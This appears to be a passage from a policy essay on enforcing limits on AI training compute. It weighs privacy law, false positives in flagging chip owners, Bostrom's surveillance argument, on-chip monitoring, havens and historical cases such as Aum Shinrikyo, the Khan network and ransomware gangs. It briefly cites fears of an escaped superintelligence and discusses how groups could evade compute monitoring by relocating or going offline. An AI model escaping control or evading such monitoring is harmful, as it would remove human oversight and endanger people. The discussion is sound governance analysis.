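European courts focus less on whether something counts as a search than on whether the state has a good enough reason for it. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government that interferes with private life must have a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, such as public safety. It must also show that the interference is "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to the aim. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar test and separately protects scientific research.

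To decide whether a measure is proportionate, a court first asks whether the measure can achieve its purpose, and then whether a less intrusive one would work as well. If the measure passes both steps, the court weighs its benefits against the harm to people's rights. Requiring ten companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would probably pass easily. A register of every graphics card would have trouble with the first step, because criminals would not register, and with the second if records of large sales produced nearly as many leads.

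The EU's Court of Justice has strictly limited the collection of data on everybody. In 2014 it struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of all their customers' communications. In 2020 it accepted that a state may order such retention when it faces a genuine and serious threat to national security, but only for a limited period and with review by a court or an independent body. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights similarly ruled that states may intercept communications in bulk if an independent body authorises the programme beforehand and others supervise it throughout. It found that the United Kingdom had not met this standard.

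Under these rulings, a government could justify intrusive measures if it convinced judges that a forbidden model might kill many thousands of people, because the threat would be serious enough. But it would need evidence that the threat was "genuine", and experts disagree about whether it is.

### From ten companies to anyone with a graphics card

At a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the rules affect only a handful of corporations. These have large legal departments, and some have asked for regulation. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international agency to verify the use of compute when he spoke in the US Senate. They think this cooperative attitude could make it easier to monitor chips than privacy critics expect. But a lower threshold would affect people Altman does not speak for.

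Those people include start-ups like Arcee at a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, university laboratories and small firms at 10²² and, under the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, hospitals and banks that train no language models. As the threshold falls, inspectors also spend more of their time in homes, where American courts protect privacy most strongly. A researcher with a few machines at home has stronger privacy rights than a corporation, and also has a right against self-incrimination, which corporations lack.

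Cheaper computing and better algorithms both push in this direction. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold meant for today's most advanced models will eventually apply to small firms that may be unable to comply. If the limit on unmonitored clusters fell as fast as the compute requirement, it would reach a single top gaming card, which is about a fifth as fast as an H100. That would take four years if the requirement fell threefold each year, or two years if it fell tenfold.

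Ball would avoid the problem by regulating frontier companies rather than individual models. That protects everybody else's privacy but does not cover the hidden groups. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe another option, keeping advanced models on the developers' servers so that people can use them only over the internet. The state then does not need to inspect ordinary computers, but the developer can see what every user does, and the police can ask for those records.

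### A thousand innocent owners

Suppose that 100,000 people and organisations own enough chips to matter, and that 10 of them are secretly training a forbidden model. The authorities have a test, based perhaps on electricity use and purchase records, that correctly flags 99% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of innocent owners. It will flag about 10 violators and 1,000 innocent owners. If *n* is the number of owners, *v* the number of violators, *s* the share of violators the test catches and *f* the share of innocent owners it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged owner is guilty is

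$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,v}{s\,v + f\,(n-v)} = \frac{9.9}{9.9 + 999.9} \approx 1\%.$$

The test gives the correct result for 99% of the people it examines, but because almost everyone is innocent, 99% of the people it flags are flagged wrongly. The table shows the results for other numbers.

| Owners | Violators | Innocent owners flagged | Violators flagged | Chance that a flagged owner is guilty |
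|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 10 million | 10 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 100,000 | 990 | 1% |
| 100,000, two independent tests | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

A lower threshold might flag more violators as well as more innocent people, as in the fourth row. Each flagged owner's odds are then no worse than before, but 100,000 innocent people come under suspicion instead of 1,000.

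American courts have never set a percentage for probable cause. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of one of three men in a car that contained cocaine, reasoning that the police could have arrested all three, which suggests that a one-in-three chance can be enough. A 1% chance is far below that. To reach one in three with 100,000 owners, the test would have to be fifty times more accurate, wrongly flagging only 0.02% of the innocent. Nobody knows how accurate a real test would be. A company that renders films or simulates the weather may use its chips in a pattern that closely resembles training.

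A second test would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to those of the first, as in the last row of the table, but they may well be related. A laboratory with an unusual electricity bill probably also has unusual purchase records, and an honest explanation for both. Repeating the same test can increase the number of innocent owners flagged. If the authorities ran it every month and each month's errors were independent, about 11,400 innocent owners would be flagged at least once in a year.

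The harm to these people depends on what the authorities do next. A letter asking an owner to show the chips to an inspector is a nuisance. Sending 1,000 such letters to find ten violators would be reasonable, but conducting 1,000 armed searches would not, at least if the forbidden models were no more dangerous than a mediocre chatbot.

### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

Whether such a loss of civil liberties could ever be justified depends on what the violators might do. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme case, in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could not keep the secret for long or remove all glass and metal from circulation, and sooner or later somebody would destroy a city. Physics happened to make nuclear bombs difficult to build, but nobody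 knew that in advance, and the next dangerous invention might be easier to make.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes by individuals and small groups, the world cannot reliably solve its most serious collective problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade.

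Threats of punishment will not stop people who are willing to die, so Bostrom concludes that the police would have to stop them before they act. In his deliberately unpleasant illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI systems watch the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

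Ordinary policing is not good enough in his scenario, and his reasoning about motives shows why. He does not know how many destructive people it would take to cause a catastrophe with a new technology, so he spreads his estimate evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of such people moves it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the estimate covers *k* orders, the risk falls by

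$$\frac{\log_{10} 2}{k} = \frac{0.30}{k},$$

which is 10% for *k* = 3 and 5% for *k* = 6. Those are the figures Bostrom gives. By the same reasoning, police who stopped half of all plots would reduce the risk by only 5 to 10%, and police who stopped nine out of ten would reduce it by between a sixth and a third.

He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The powers he has in mind are meant to prevent acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and he says he is not judging whether their benefits outweigh their dangers. He also recommends starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and know-your-customer rules for suppliers of biological equipment.

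As long as training a dangerous model takes hundreds of specialised chips, the police can concentrate on the small and partly identifiable group of people who could do it. Bostrom notes that a new technology may go through such a period before it becomes easy to use, and that targeted controls can buy time for more lasting measures. His argument for watching everyone would apply to AI training only if a home computer became enough to train such a model, and to inference only if a published model were dangerous enough by itself.

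Bostrom also worries that a surveillance system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. A state could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he concedes that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on.

### Abuse, error and permanence

Critics question whether the danger is real. The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that technological development may not continue. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that destruction is becoming so easy and warns against relying too much on governance. The point that few people want a catastrophe is weaker than it looks, because in Bostrom's worst cases one person is enough to cause one. But it still counts against building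 a system that restricts civil liberties to prevent a danger that may never arise.

Governments can also abuse monitoring powers. In the 1960s the FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King on grounds of national security. After 2001 the National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' telephone calls to look for terrorists. An independent oversight board reviewed the programme in 2014 and found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. A system for monitoring AI training would contain other information that officials might be tempted to misuse, including companies' trade secrets and the research plans of the government's critics.

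Mistakes would do damage too, even under an honest government. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In the example of the 100,000 chip owners, the test flags innocent people and plotters in exactly that ratio. He also mentions that a frightened state might imprison anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting such an attack, and the flagged owners are almost exactly at that level.

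The most serious objection is that a bad government with these powers might never lose them. Bostrom himself says that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government in the wrong hands could mean "game over for political progress". Suppose, using invented numbers, that surveillance cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.1%, but creates a 0.5% chance each year that a tyranny becomes permanent. Over fifty years, the risk of catastrophe falls from 39% to 5%, while the risk of permanent tyranny rises from nothing to 22%. The closer someone thinks permanent tyranny is to being as bad as extinction, the less they would gain from this exchange. If the yearly risk of catastrophe without surveillance is really 0.01% rather than 1%, surveillance adds far more risk of tyranny than the risk of catastrophe it removes.

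Bostrom replies that even if surveillance brings a risk of tyranny, a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one that a panicked government would build after an attack. That is plausible, since governments did expand surveillance quickly after 2001. But the argument holds only if the careful system stays careful after an attack, when a frightened public would be demanding that the government use it fully.

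### Monitoring inside the chip

Ball opposes using chips that report on their own use to police AI, though they seem to offer a way to do it without watching people. He writes that such chips could, in theory, check directly for malicious use of a model, which would free developers of open-weight models from a duty they cannot fulfill. But he argues that, at the least, the state would be ordering manufacturers to put a security hole in all advanced AI hardware. At worst, the government would have a back door through which it could watch all the computing on those chips.

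Ball illustrates the first danger with an American law that requires telephone companies to build in access for police wiretaps. Chinese hackers who broke into American telecommunications networks exploited that access. A similar hole in AI chips could expose the secrets of every company that trains a model. Ball also expects some users to move to an underground market. People can already run sophisticated models on consumer hardware, so an older chip without monitoring would be more attractive than a monitored one.

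The strength of this objection depends on what the chip reports. If it only answers a signal to show its rough location, it reveals little, and a hacker would gain little by intercepting the answer. Ball's description fits a chip that examines its owner's calculations. A remote off switch is dangerous for another reason, because an enemy who got the codes could shut down a country's data centres.

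Bernabei and colleagues favour a middle course in which the chip would record only what an inspector needs, such as whether a training run has passed a compute threshold, and never the training data. They also suggest snapshots of the model's parameters, but those are among a developer's most valuable secrets. They ask who could see the snapshots, and expect companies to resist. In 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid somebody else to break into it before a court could hear the dispute, so nobody knows whether the government could have forced Apple to cooperate.

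In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a Russian law that required a messaging service to be able to decrypt its users' messages. The judges held that the requirement was disproportionate because weakening the encryption for a few suspects would weaken it for everyone. A rule that made all AI chips less secure to catch ten violators could fail for the same reason.

### Keeping the powers narrow

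The simplest safeguard is a high threshold. It spares nearly everyone from inspection and greatly reduces false alarms, because inspectors can visit every company above the threshold instead of using a statistical test to decide whom to suspect. However, 300 chips in a rented unit stay below it. Whether that gap justifies a stricter rule depends on whether groups like the twenty could train a catastrophic model.

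Technical methods can reduce what inspectors learn. Bostrom describes "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use a surveillance system, and each official sees only what the task requires. For AI, a data centre could regularly deposit digital fingerprints of its training work. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file. It does not reveal the contents, but it changes if anyone alters them. If a question came up later, the developer could show the original files to a trusted inspector, who would check that they match the fingerprints. This protects honest developers well, but it does not help find a group that never deposits a fingerprint.

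Warrants help most in cases like that, because they direct the intrusion at people against whom there is already some evidence, such as a seller's record of unregistered chips. In the example of the 100,000 owners, the police would need better evidence before they could search any of the 1,010 flagged. Finding it takes time, and a small group might finish its run first. The law allows officers to enter without a warrant in an emergency, but they would have to convince a court afterwards that there was one.

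Sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, are meant to keep temporary measures from becoming permanent, but their record is mixed. The provision that the US government used to justify collecting telephone records in bulk was originally due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed it repeatedly, and it did not lapse until 2020. Congress banned the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. The expiry dates forced Congress to debate the law, but debate was of little use while most people did not know what the government was doing. A sunset clause for AI monitoring would work better if the authorities also had to publish how many owners they had flagged and searched, and how many of these turned out to be innocent.

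### Aum Shinrikyo

Too much caution in policing can also lead to deaths. The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing at least 12 people and injuring thousands. Japan had a capable police force, and Aum was a large organization. According to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996), it had about 50,000 members, most of them in Russia, and assets of more than $1 billion. An intensive investigation later found that it had acquired more than 100 tons of chemical ingredients.

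The police had years of warnings. In November 1989 Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented families of Aum members, disappeared with his wife and baby son, and an Aum badge was found in their flat. Members of the group had murdered all three. In 1993 Aum released anthrax spores from a building in Tokyo. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* reports that some pets and birds died and that neighbours complained about the smell, though the spores injured nobody. Health officials asked to look inside the building but did not insist when the members refused.

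In June 1994 Aum sprayed sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of three judges who were hearing a case against it. The attack killed eight people and injured hundreds. The Strategist notes that the police again failed to connect the attack to Aum. They instead suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, an innocent local man who had called for help and whose wife was in a coma from the gas. Officers searched his house and found ordinary chemicals, and newspapers treated him as the likely culprit for months.

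The usual explanation for why the police were slow to act against Aum is that they were afraid to interfere with a religion. Aum had gained official status as a religious corporation in August 1989, and Japanese law required officials to take special care not to infringe religious freedom. The memory of the state's persecution of religious groups in the 1930s and 1940s made the issue sensitive, and Aum was quick to sue its critics. The police were also slow because the evidence was split among several prefectural forces and making sarin was not yet a crime in itself.

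Legal protection cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the constitution never prevented the police from getting a warrant. Late in 1994 they found traces of sarin production in soil near Aum's main compound. After members kidnapped a man in Tokyo in February 1995, the police prepared large-scale searches for 22 March. Aum's leaders learned of the plan and attacked the subway two days earlier, apparently to disrupt the raid. The police then searched the compound under laws that had been in force all along. Evidence from 1989 or 1993 might have justified an earlier search of particular buildings, without surveillance of the whole population.

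Earlier action might have achieved a lot, because Aum needed years to get its weapons to work. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on new information from key insiders to describe the group's difficulty producing chemical and biological agents. Twenty people training a model for 130 days would give the police far less time, without physical warning signs such as strange smells or dead birds.

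Japan made the production and possession of sarin a crime in April 1995. In 1997 an independent commission refused to ban Aum outright under an older security law, because it no longer considered the group a sufficient threat. Parliament passed a narrower law in 1999, which allows the authorities to monitor and inspect a group for up to three years at a time. They have renewed the monitoring order against Aum's successors each time it expired. The law applies only to organisations that have already committed indiscriminate mass murder, so the police could not have used it against Aum before the Matsumoto attack.

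## Why do havens persist where a state is unwilling or unable to act?

In March 1995, Japanese police could raid Aum Shinrikyo's compound because it was in Japan. No foreign force could lawfully have raided it without Japan's permission, however good its information. This rule makes havens possible, places where the local government doesn't stop people from doing what other countries forbid.

### Why outsiders need the local state

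International law allows a state to make rules about conduct abroad, and many states use this power to prosecute their own citizens for bribing foreign officials. But a state may not send its police to enforce those rules on another state's territory without that state's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this principle in 1927, in a case about a collision between a French ship and a Turkish one. When Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the United Nations Security Council asked Israel to make reparation to Argentina, though few people doubted that Eichmann deserved a trial.

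International bodies also depend on local consent. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that no external actor can force states to comply with an arms control agreement. The IAEA can only report violations, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), while the Security Council has the power to impose UN sanctions or authorise force. Baker quotes an IAEA history that says governments would once have considered even unannounced inspections an unacceptable violation of their sovereignty.

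If Congress banned the twenty people's training run, they could try to ship their 300 H100s from Ohio to a country without such a ban. American prosecutors could still charge them if the law covered Americans abroad. To get them back, the United States would normally have to request extradition. Most extradition treaties cover only acts that are crimes in both countries, so a host with no limit on training would have no grounds to hand them over.

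Even a state that is willing to act can be slow. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama reported that foreign governments waited about ten months on average for electronic records they requested from the United States. In that time, the non-state group developing AI could perform 10²⁴ FLOP of computation twice over.

Outsiders have substitutes for most of what the local police can do, but the substitutes are much weaker.

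| Local police | Outsiders |
|---|---|
| Informants who know the building or the people | Defectors, spies and intercepted messages |
| Records of sales, rent, payments and electricity | Whatever records a foreign bank or chip seller holds |
| A search of the premises | Satellite images, on which 38 servers in an industrial unit are invisible |
| Seizure of the chips | Refusal to sell more chips |
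| Arrest and trial | Charges that matter only if the suspect travels |

If local police have a 20% chance of discovering the group during its 130-day run, outsiders who are a tenth as likely to discover it in any given month would have about a 2% chance over the same period. Outsiders may also be unable to use what they learn, because an intelligence agency that shows its evidence to a foreign court could expose the spy who supplied it.

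### Two kinds of failure

The treaty that created the International Criminal Court has careful definitions of an unwilling and an unable state, because the court can take a case only if the state with jurisdiction is one or the other. A state is unwilling if it holds proceedings to shield the suspect, delays without good reason, or lets the proceedings lose their independence. It is unable if its courts have collapsed or are unavailable, so that it cannot arrest the suspect or collect the evidence. (The same two words appear in a disputed doctrine about using force abroad.)

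A state might be unwilling to act against an AI group because it taxes the group or expects a copy of the finished model, because the members have powerful friends, or because their work annoys a rival. It might also sincerely distrust the rule. France's AI commission complained that the 2023 American executive order would reinforce American dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere, as Bernabei and colleagues report. They expect that countries building new AI industries, such as Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, may be reluctant to join a regime led by the United States.

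An unable state would stop the group if it could. It may lack officials who can recognise a training cluster, courts that can issue a warrant in time, or police in the province where the group has settled.

A simple inequality shows why the remedies differ. Let *B* be what a state gains by leaving the group alone, *C* the cost of stopping it, *R* the reward that outsiders offer for stopping it, and *S* the penalty for failing to. If outsiders have a chance *q* of finding out about the group, a state that cares only about these amounts will act when

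$$R + qS > B + C.$$

Suppose *B* is $3 million, *C* is $1 million, and there is no reward. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding out, the penalty must exceed $40 million to give the state a reason to act. In a country where the government would first have to retake a province from a militia, *C* might be $1 billion. The same $40 million penalty would only make that state poorer and less able to act. Foreign training and equipment could lower *C*, but would do little to change the behaviour of a state that could already afford to act and preferred not to.

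Outsiders cannot observe *C* directly, so a government that profits from the group has a reason to feign inability and receive aid rather than penalties. Outsiders could test its claim by offering to send inspectors and pay for the operation, asking only for permission. A government that really lacks the means has less reason to refuse than one that is pretending. The test is unreliable, however, because a weak government may refuse for fear of foreign spies, and a dishonest one may accept and then warn the group beforehand. Giving aid in stages and watching how the government uses it probably works better. If a government has trained officers and a working court but still hasn't searched an address it received months ago, lack of capacity is no longer a good explanation.

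Many real cases are mixtures. A national government may want to enforce the rule while a provincial governor takes the group's money.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, also sold the technology abroad. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) describes a network of experts, suppliers and front companies that helped Iran, Libya and North Korea. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA when the network became public, called it "the Walmart of private sector proliferation", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group.

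The suppliers divided the work among several countries, so each government could see only part of it. The suppliers included the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, who admitted to supplying goods and expertise in Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Malaysia and elsewhere, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Closing the Tinners Swiss Criminal Case*. A centrifuge part can pass for ordinary precision engineering. Malaysian police investigated a factory that had made parts for Libya and concluded that it had broken no Malaysian law.

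Outsiders exposed the network through intelligence work. Urs Tinner said on Swiss television that he had helped the CIA stop the network's assistance to Libya, the Arms Control Association reports. Swiss prosecutors said there was evidence that the Tinners had tampered with centrifuge parts to stop them working properly in Libya, according to Libya Business News' *3 Swiss Guilty of Aiding Libyan Nuclear Program* (2012). In October 2003 a German ship carrying parts from Dubai to Libya diverted to Italy, where officials seized them. Two months later Libya announced it was giving up its weapons programme.

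The outsiders had much less success in getting anyone punished.

| Person | Where the case was | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Pakistan | Pardon, then five years of house arrest |
| B. S. A. Tahir, Khan's middleman | Malaysia | Four years of detention without trial |
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | 50 months, covered by time in custody |
| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | 41 months, covered by time in custody |
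| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Two years, suspended |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Five and a half years |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | 18 years, suspended |

Urs Tinner had spent 1,536 days in custody and Marco Tinner 1,237, almost exactly the length of their sentences, so neither had to return to prison (Swissinfo, *Tinner family avoids jail*). In December 2008, the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis was shocked that no alleged middleman, except possibly Lerch, had served a day in prison after a conviction (Lewis (2008), *Urs Walks*). In January 2009, almost five years after Khan's confession, the United States put financial sanctions on 13 people from Khan's network, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

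Pakistan was unwilling to act against Khan because he was a national hero and a trial could have revealed how much the army knew. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him and never let foreign investigators question him. In the other countries, the difficulty was more often that evidence and jurisdiction were divided between states. German prosecutors could not charge Lerch with treason, and two potential witnesses, Tahir and Wisser, were in Malaysia and South Africa, according to the Arms Control Association.

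A country that wants a network stopped may still not want all its members prosecuted. The United States lobbied Switzerland not to indict the Tinners and to destroy sensitive evidence, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Swiss government decided in 2007 to destroy it. The Institute for Science and International Security says the United States was a major beneficiary of the Tinners' plea bargain, because a full trial would probably have exposed evidence that Washington wanted to keep secret.

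The Khan case shows that outsiders can break up a private network that spans many countries. But it took them a long time, and they had repeated chances to intercept something because the network had to keep shipping heavy, recognisable goods for years. A group that already owns its chips has nothing more to ship, and it can send the finished model over the internet.

### Ransomware gangs

Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers, encrypt the files and demand money for the key. Many of their leaders live in Russia, whose constitution forbids extraditing citizens. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that about three-quarters of the ransom money paid in 2021 went to gangs very likely linked to Russia. Some of these gangs wrote their software so that it would not run on computers set to Russian, which spared local organisations and gave Russian police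 little reason to act.

Pressure on the Russian government worked once. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. President Biden raised the problem of such gangs with President Putin at a summit in June. The following January, Russia's security service searched 25 addresses and detained 14 suspected members of another gang, REvil, saying that it had acted on an American request. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the cooperation ended. Russian courts eventually convicted at least eight of the suspects but released four of them in 2025 because of time already served.

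Police elsewhere mostly catch people who travel, and a gang member who stays in Russia avoids that risk. Poland arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian who had worked with REvil, when he crossed its border in October 2021. It extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison.

Police can also attack the gangs' servers, many of which are outside Russia. In February 2024 police from ten countries took down 34 servers belonging to LockBit, then the most active gang. LockBit had a new site running within a week, but three months later the British police reported that its monthly attacks in the United Kingdom had fallen by 73%, and that the number of criminals using its software had fallen from 194 to 69. They had also published the name of its alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, which made it harder for other criminals to trust him, but he was still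 free in Russia.

Takedowns can also fail badly. The FBI seized sites belonging to the BlackCat gang in December 2023 and helped hundreds of victims recover their files. The gang responded by lifting its ban on attacking hospitals. Two months later, one of its partners attacked Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments, and stole data on about 190 million people. The company's owner paid a $22 million ransom.

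Chainalysis estimates that total ransom payments fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Takedowns probably contributed, though more victims also refused to pay. A fall of about a third is useful when the harm consists of many separate thefts, but it would be of little use if a single success could cause a catastrophe.

The takedowns also worked because ransomware gangs are businesses that need a website, a reputation and a steady supply of partners and victims, all of which outsiders can damage from abroad. But a group that trains a model on its own chips can disconnect from the internet after downloading its data.

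### Resolution 1540

The Khan affair showed that many countries had no law against what the network was doing on their territory. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to stop non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must pass and enforce laws against this, account for and secure dangerous materials, and control exports and borders. According to APLN's *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the resolution also covers activities that older agreements missed, including transit and the financing of shipments. It is the closest existing model for a global duty to police private AI development.

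The UN Security Council made Resolution 1540 binding but attached no sanctions or other means of enforcement, as the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains. It also set no deadline. Supporters say the aim is raising standards, "not pointing fingers", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. A group of nine experts supports the work worldwide, and some of these posts have recently been vacant.

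By August 2025, 185 of the 193 member states had sent at least one report on their measures, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). The committee wrote to the other eight again in September, but according to its next briefing, eight states still had not reported. Only 39 states had ever submitted a voluntary action plan.

The 1540 Committee keeps a table of the measures each country has reported. According to the Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years*, states had filled in 56% of the fields by the committee's 2022 review, about 6% more than in 2016. If that means six percentage points, the table would be full in about 2066 at the same rate. A filled field shows only that a government has reported a measure, not that anyone enforces it.

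Part of the shortfall is a lack of capacity. In June 2025 the committee had 33 open requests for assistance from 24 states, and it tries to match such requests with governments and organisations that offer help. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reports that members of the Security Council complained in March 2026 of uneven capacities and limited access to technical assistance, particularly in developing countries. Six of the eleven countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed export control laws. This is progress for a region that makes and ships a great deal of electronics, but it took more than twenty years.

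A government can do little to enforce its laws in territory it no longer controls. The Islamic State group seized the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, used the university's laboratories and made sulphur mustard, a chemical weapon. The Iraqi government could not have inspected the laboratories while the group held the city. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found that the group had used sulphur mustard in Syria in August 2015.

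The resolution still had some use. It gave governments a legal reason to offer help and to ask awkward questions, and two of Khan's main transit and manufacturing countries passed export control laws, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. Nobody knows how many weapons projects such laws have prevented. But if a comparable AI resolution spread at the same rate, better algorithms would make its compute threshold obsolete long before most countries enforced it.

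### Moving people and computers

AI developers can move more easily than nuclear engineers. China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining gives some idea of how quickly large numbers of specialised computers can move too. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from almost half in April to nothing in July, while the shares of the United States and Kazakhstan roughly doubled. By September China's share was back above a fifth, apparently because miners had gone into hiding. Worldwide mining capacity had recovered by about the end of the year.

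The group's 38 servers would probably fit into one shipping container. Governments that control the export of AI chips could stop the container, but they would find it harder to stop the people. Khan, for example, worked for a Dutch company in the early 1970s, learned about the centrifuges of a European consortium, and left for Pakistan with the designs in 1975. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons.

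The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, argues that a country outside the treaty would gain a disproportionate advantage if even a few leading researchers moved there. It also worries that member states could secretly send research to such a country. The draft treaty's restrictions on research would therefore apply to the companies and citizens of member states anywhere in the world. Researchers who left to do banned work would risk arrest, at least when they came home, and those who stayed could get paid positions in safer research.

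These rules would probably deter someone with a family, a house and a career in California, but they would have less effect on a researcher who believes the ban is wrong and is willing to leave for good. They would also give people who are thinking of leaving a reason to go before a ban takes effect. A rule against teaching foreigners or travelling to certain countries would burden many people who have no plans to leave.

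Relocation would also bring the host government rewards such as salaries, taxes, prestige and perhaps early access to a powerful model. Companies outside the treaty could sell AI services more cheaply because they would not have to comply. The MIRI team proposes banning imports of these services and offering new members supervised access to computing clusters in member states. But each country that joins makes the remaining havens more valuable, since developers who want to escape the ban have fewer places to go. If 20 countries stay outside and each has an independent 10% chance of becoming a haven, the chance of at least one is 88%.

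Kazakhstan's experience suggests that a haven may not stay welcoming. The cryptocurrency miners who arrived in 2021 used so much electricity that the country ran short, and in January 2022 the grid operator cut them off. A large AI data centre could lose its host's support in the same way, but the group of twenty would not, because it needs only about 0.4 megawatts.

AI also differs from ransomware in who would suffer. A gang can spare victims in its host country, but the escaped superintelligence that Scher and colleagues fear would kill people there too. A government that shared this fear would have good reason to stop the group without outside pressure. The hard cases would be governments that do not believe in the danger, or that expect the model to endanger only foreigners because the group plans to use it to hack them. Better evidence of the danger could persuade a sceptical government,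 but not one that wants its rivals hacked.

### Too few inspectors

Countries that want to enforce a limit may not have anyone who knows how. A person who can judge from code and data whether a training run is dangerous can usually earn far more at an AI company than in a ministry. Small countries have the fewest such people. The MIRI team expects small countries to hesitate to join a treaty because monitoring would be expensive relative to their economies. The team wants richer members to share the cost.

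The expertise a country needs depends on the rule it is enforcing. Officers enforcing the draft treaty's ban on unregistered clusters mainly have to recognise and count chips, which they could learn from a short course and a list of model numbers. Checking what a registered cluster is calculating takes specialists, but a few international inspectors could do this for many countries. So a strict possession rule, which raises serious privacy problems in rich democracies, may be the only kind of rule a poor country could enforce by itself.

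Training doesn't help much if the government cannot safely send anyone to the site. In eastern Myanmar, criminals run large online fraud centres in towns controlled by armed groups. In February 2025, neighbouring Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet to several of these towns. The armed groups then released about 7,000 workers, many of whom had been held captive, but some centres kept operating with generators and satellite internet. A diesel generator could also power 300 H100s.

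### When pressure has worked

Despite these difficulties, several governments have changed their conduct under outside pressure, including some that were profiting from the activity.

| Target | What changed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Libya's nuclear programme | Libya gave up the programme and its equipment | Nine months of talks, after more than a decade of sanctions |
| Countries with weak money-laundering laws | All 23 countries on an international blacklist reformed enough to get off it | Up to six years |
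| Swiss banking secrecy | Switzerland began sending account data to foreign tax authorities automatically | About nine years |
| REvil in Russia | Police detained 14 suspects | Seven months |

The Financial Action Task Force's blacklist is perhaps the closest parallel to an AI treaty. The task force, which major economies set up to fight money laundering, listed 15 countries and territories in June 2000 and added eight more the following year. Banks elsewhere began to treat customers from the listed places with suspicion, and by October 2006 all 23 had left the list. They got off it by passing laws and setting up agencies, which is easier to verify than a fall in crime, but money laundering continued.

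Switzerland gave way on bank secrecy because its banks would have lost more by being shut out of the American market than they earned from the haven. In 2009 UBS, the largest of them, paid $780 million to settle charges that it had helped Americans evade tax, and the Swiss government later agreed to hand over data on about 4,450 accounts.

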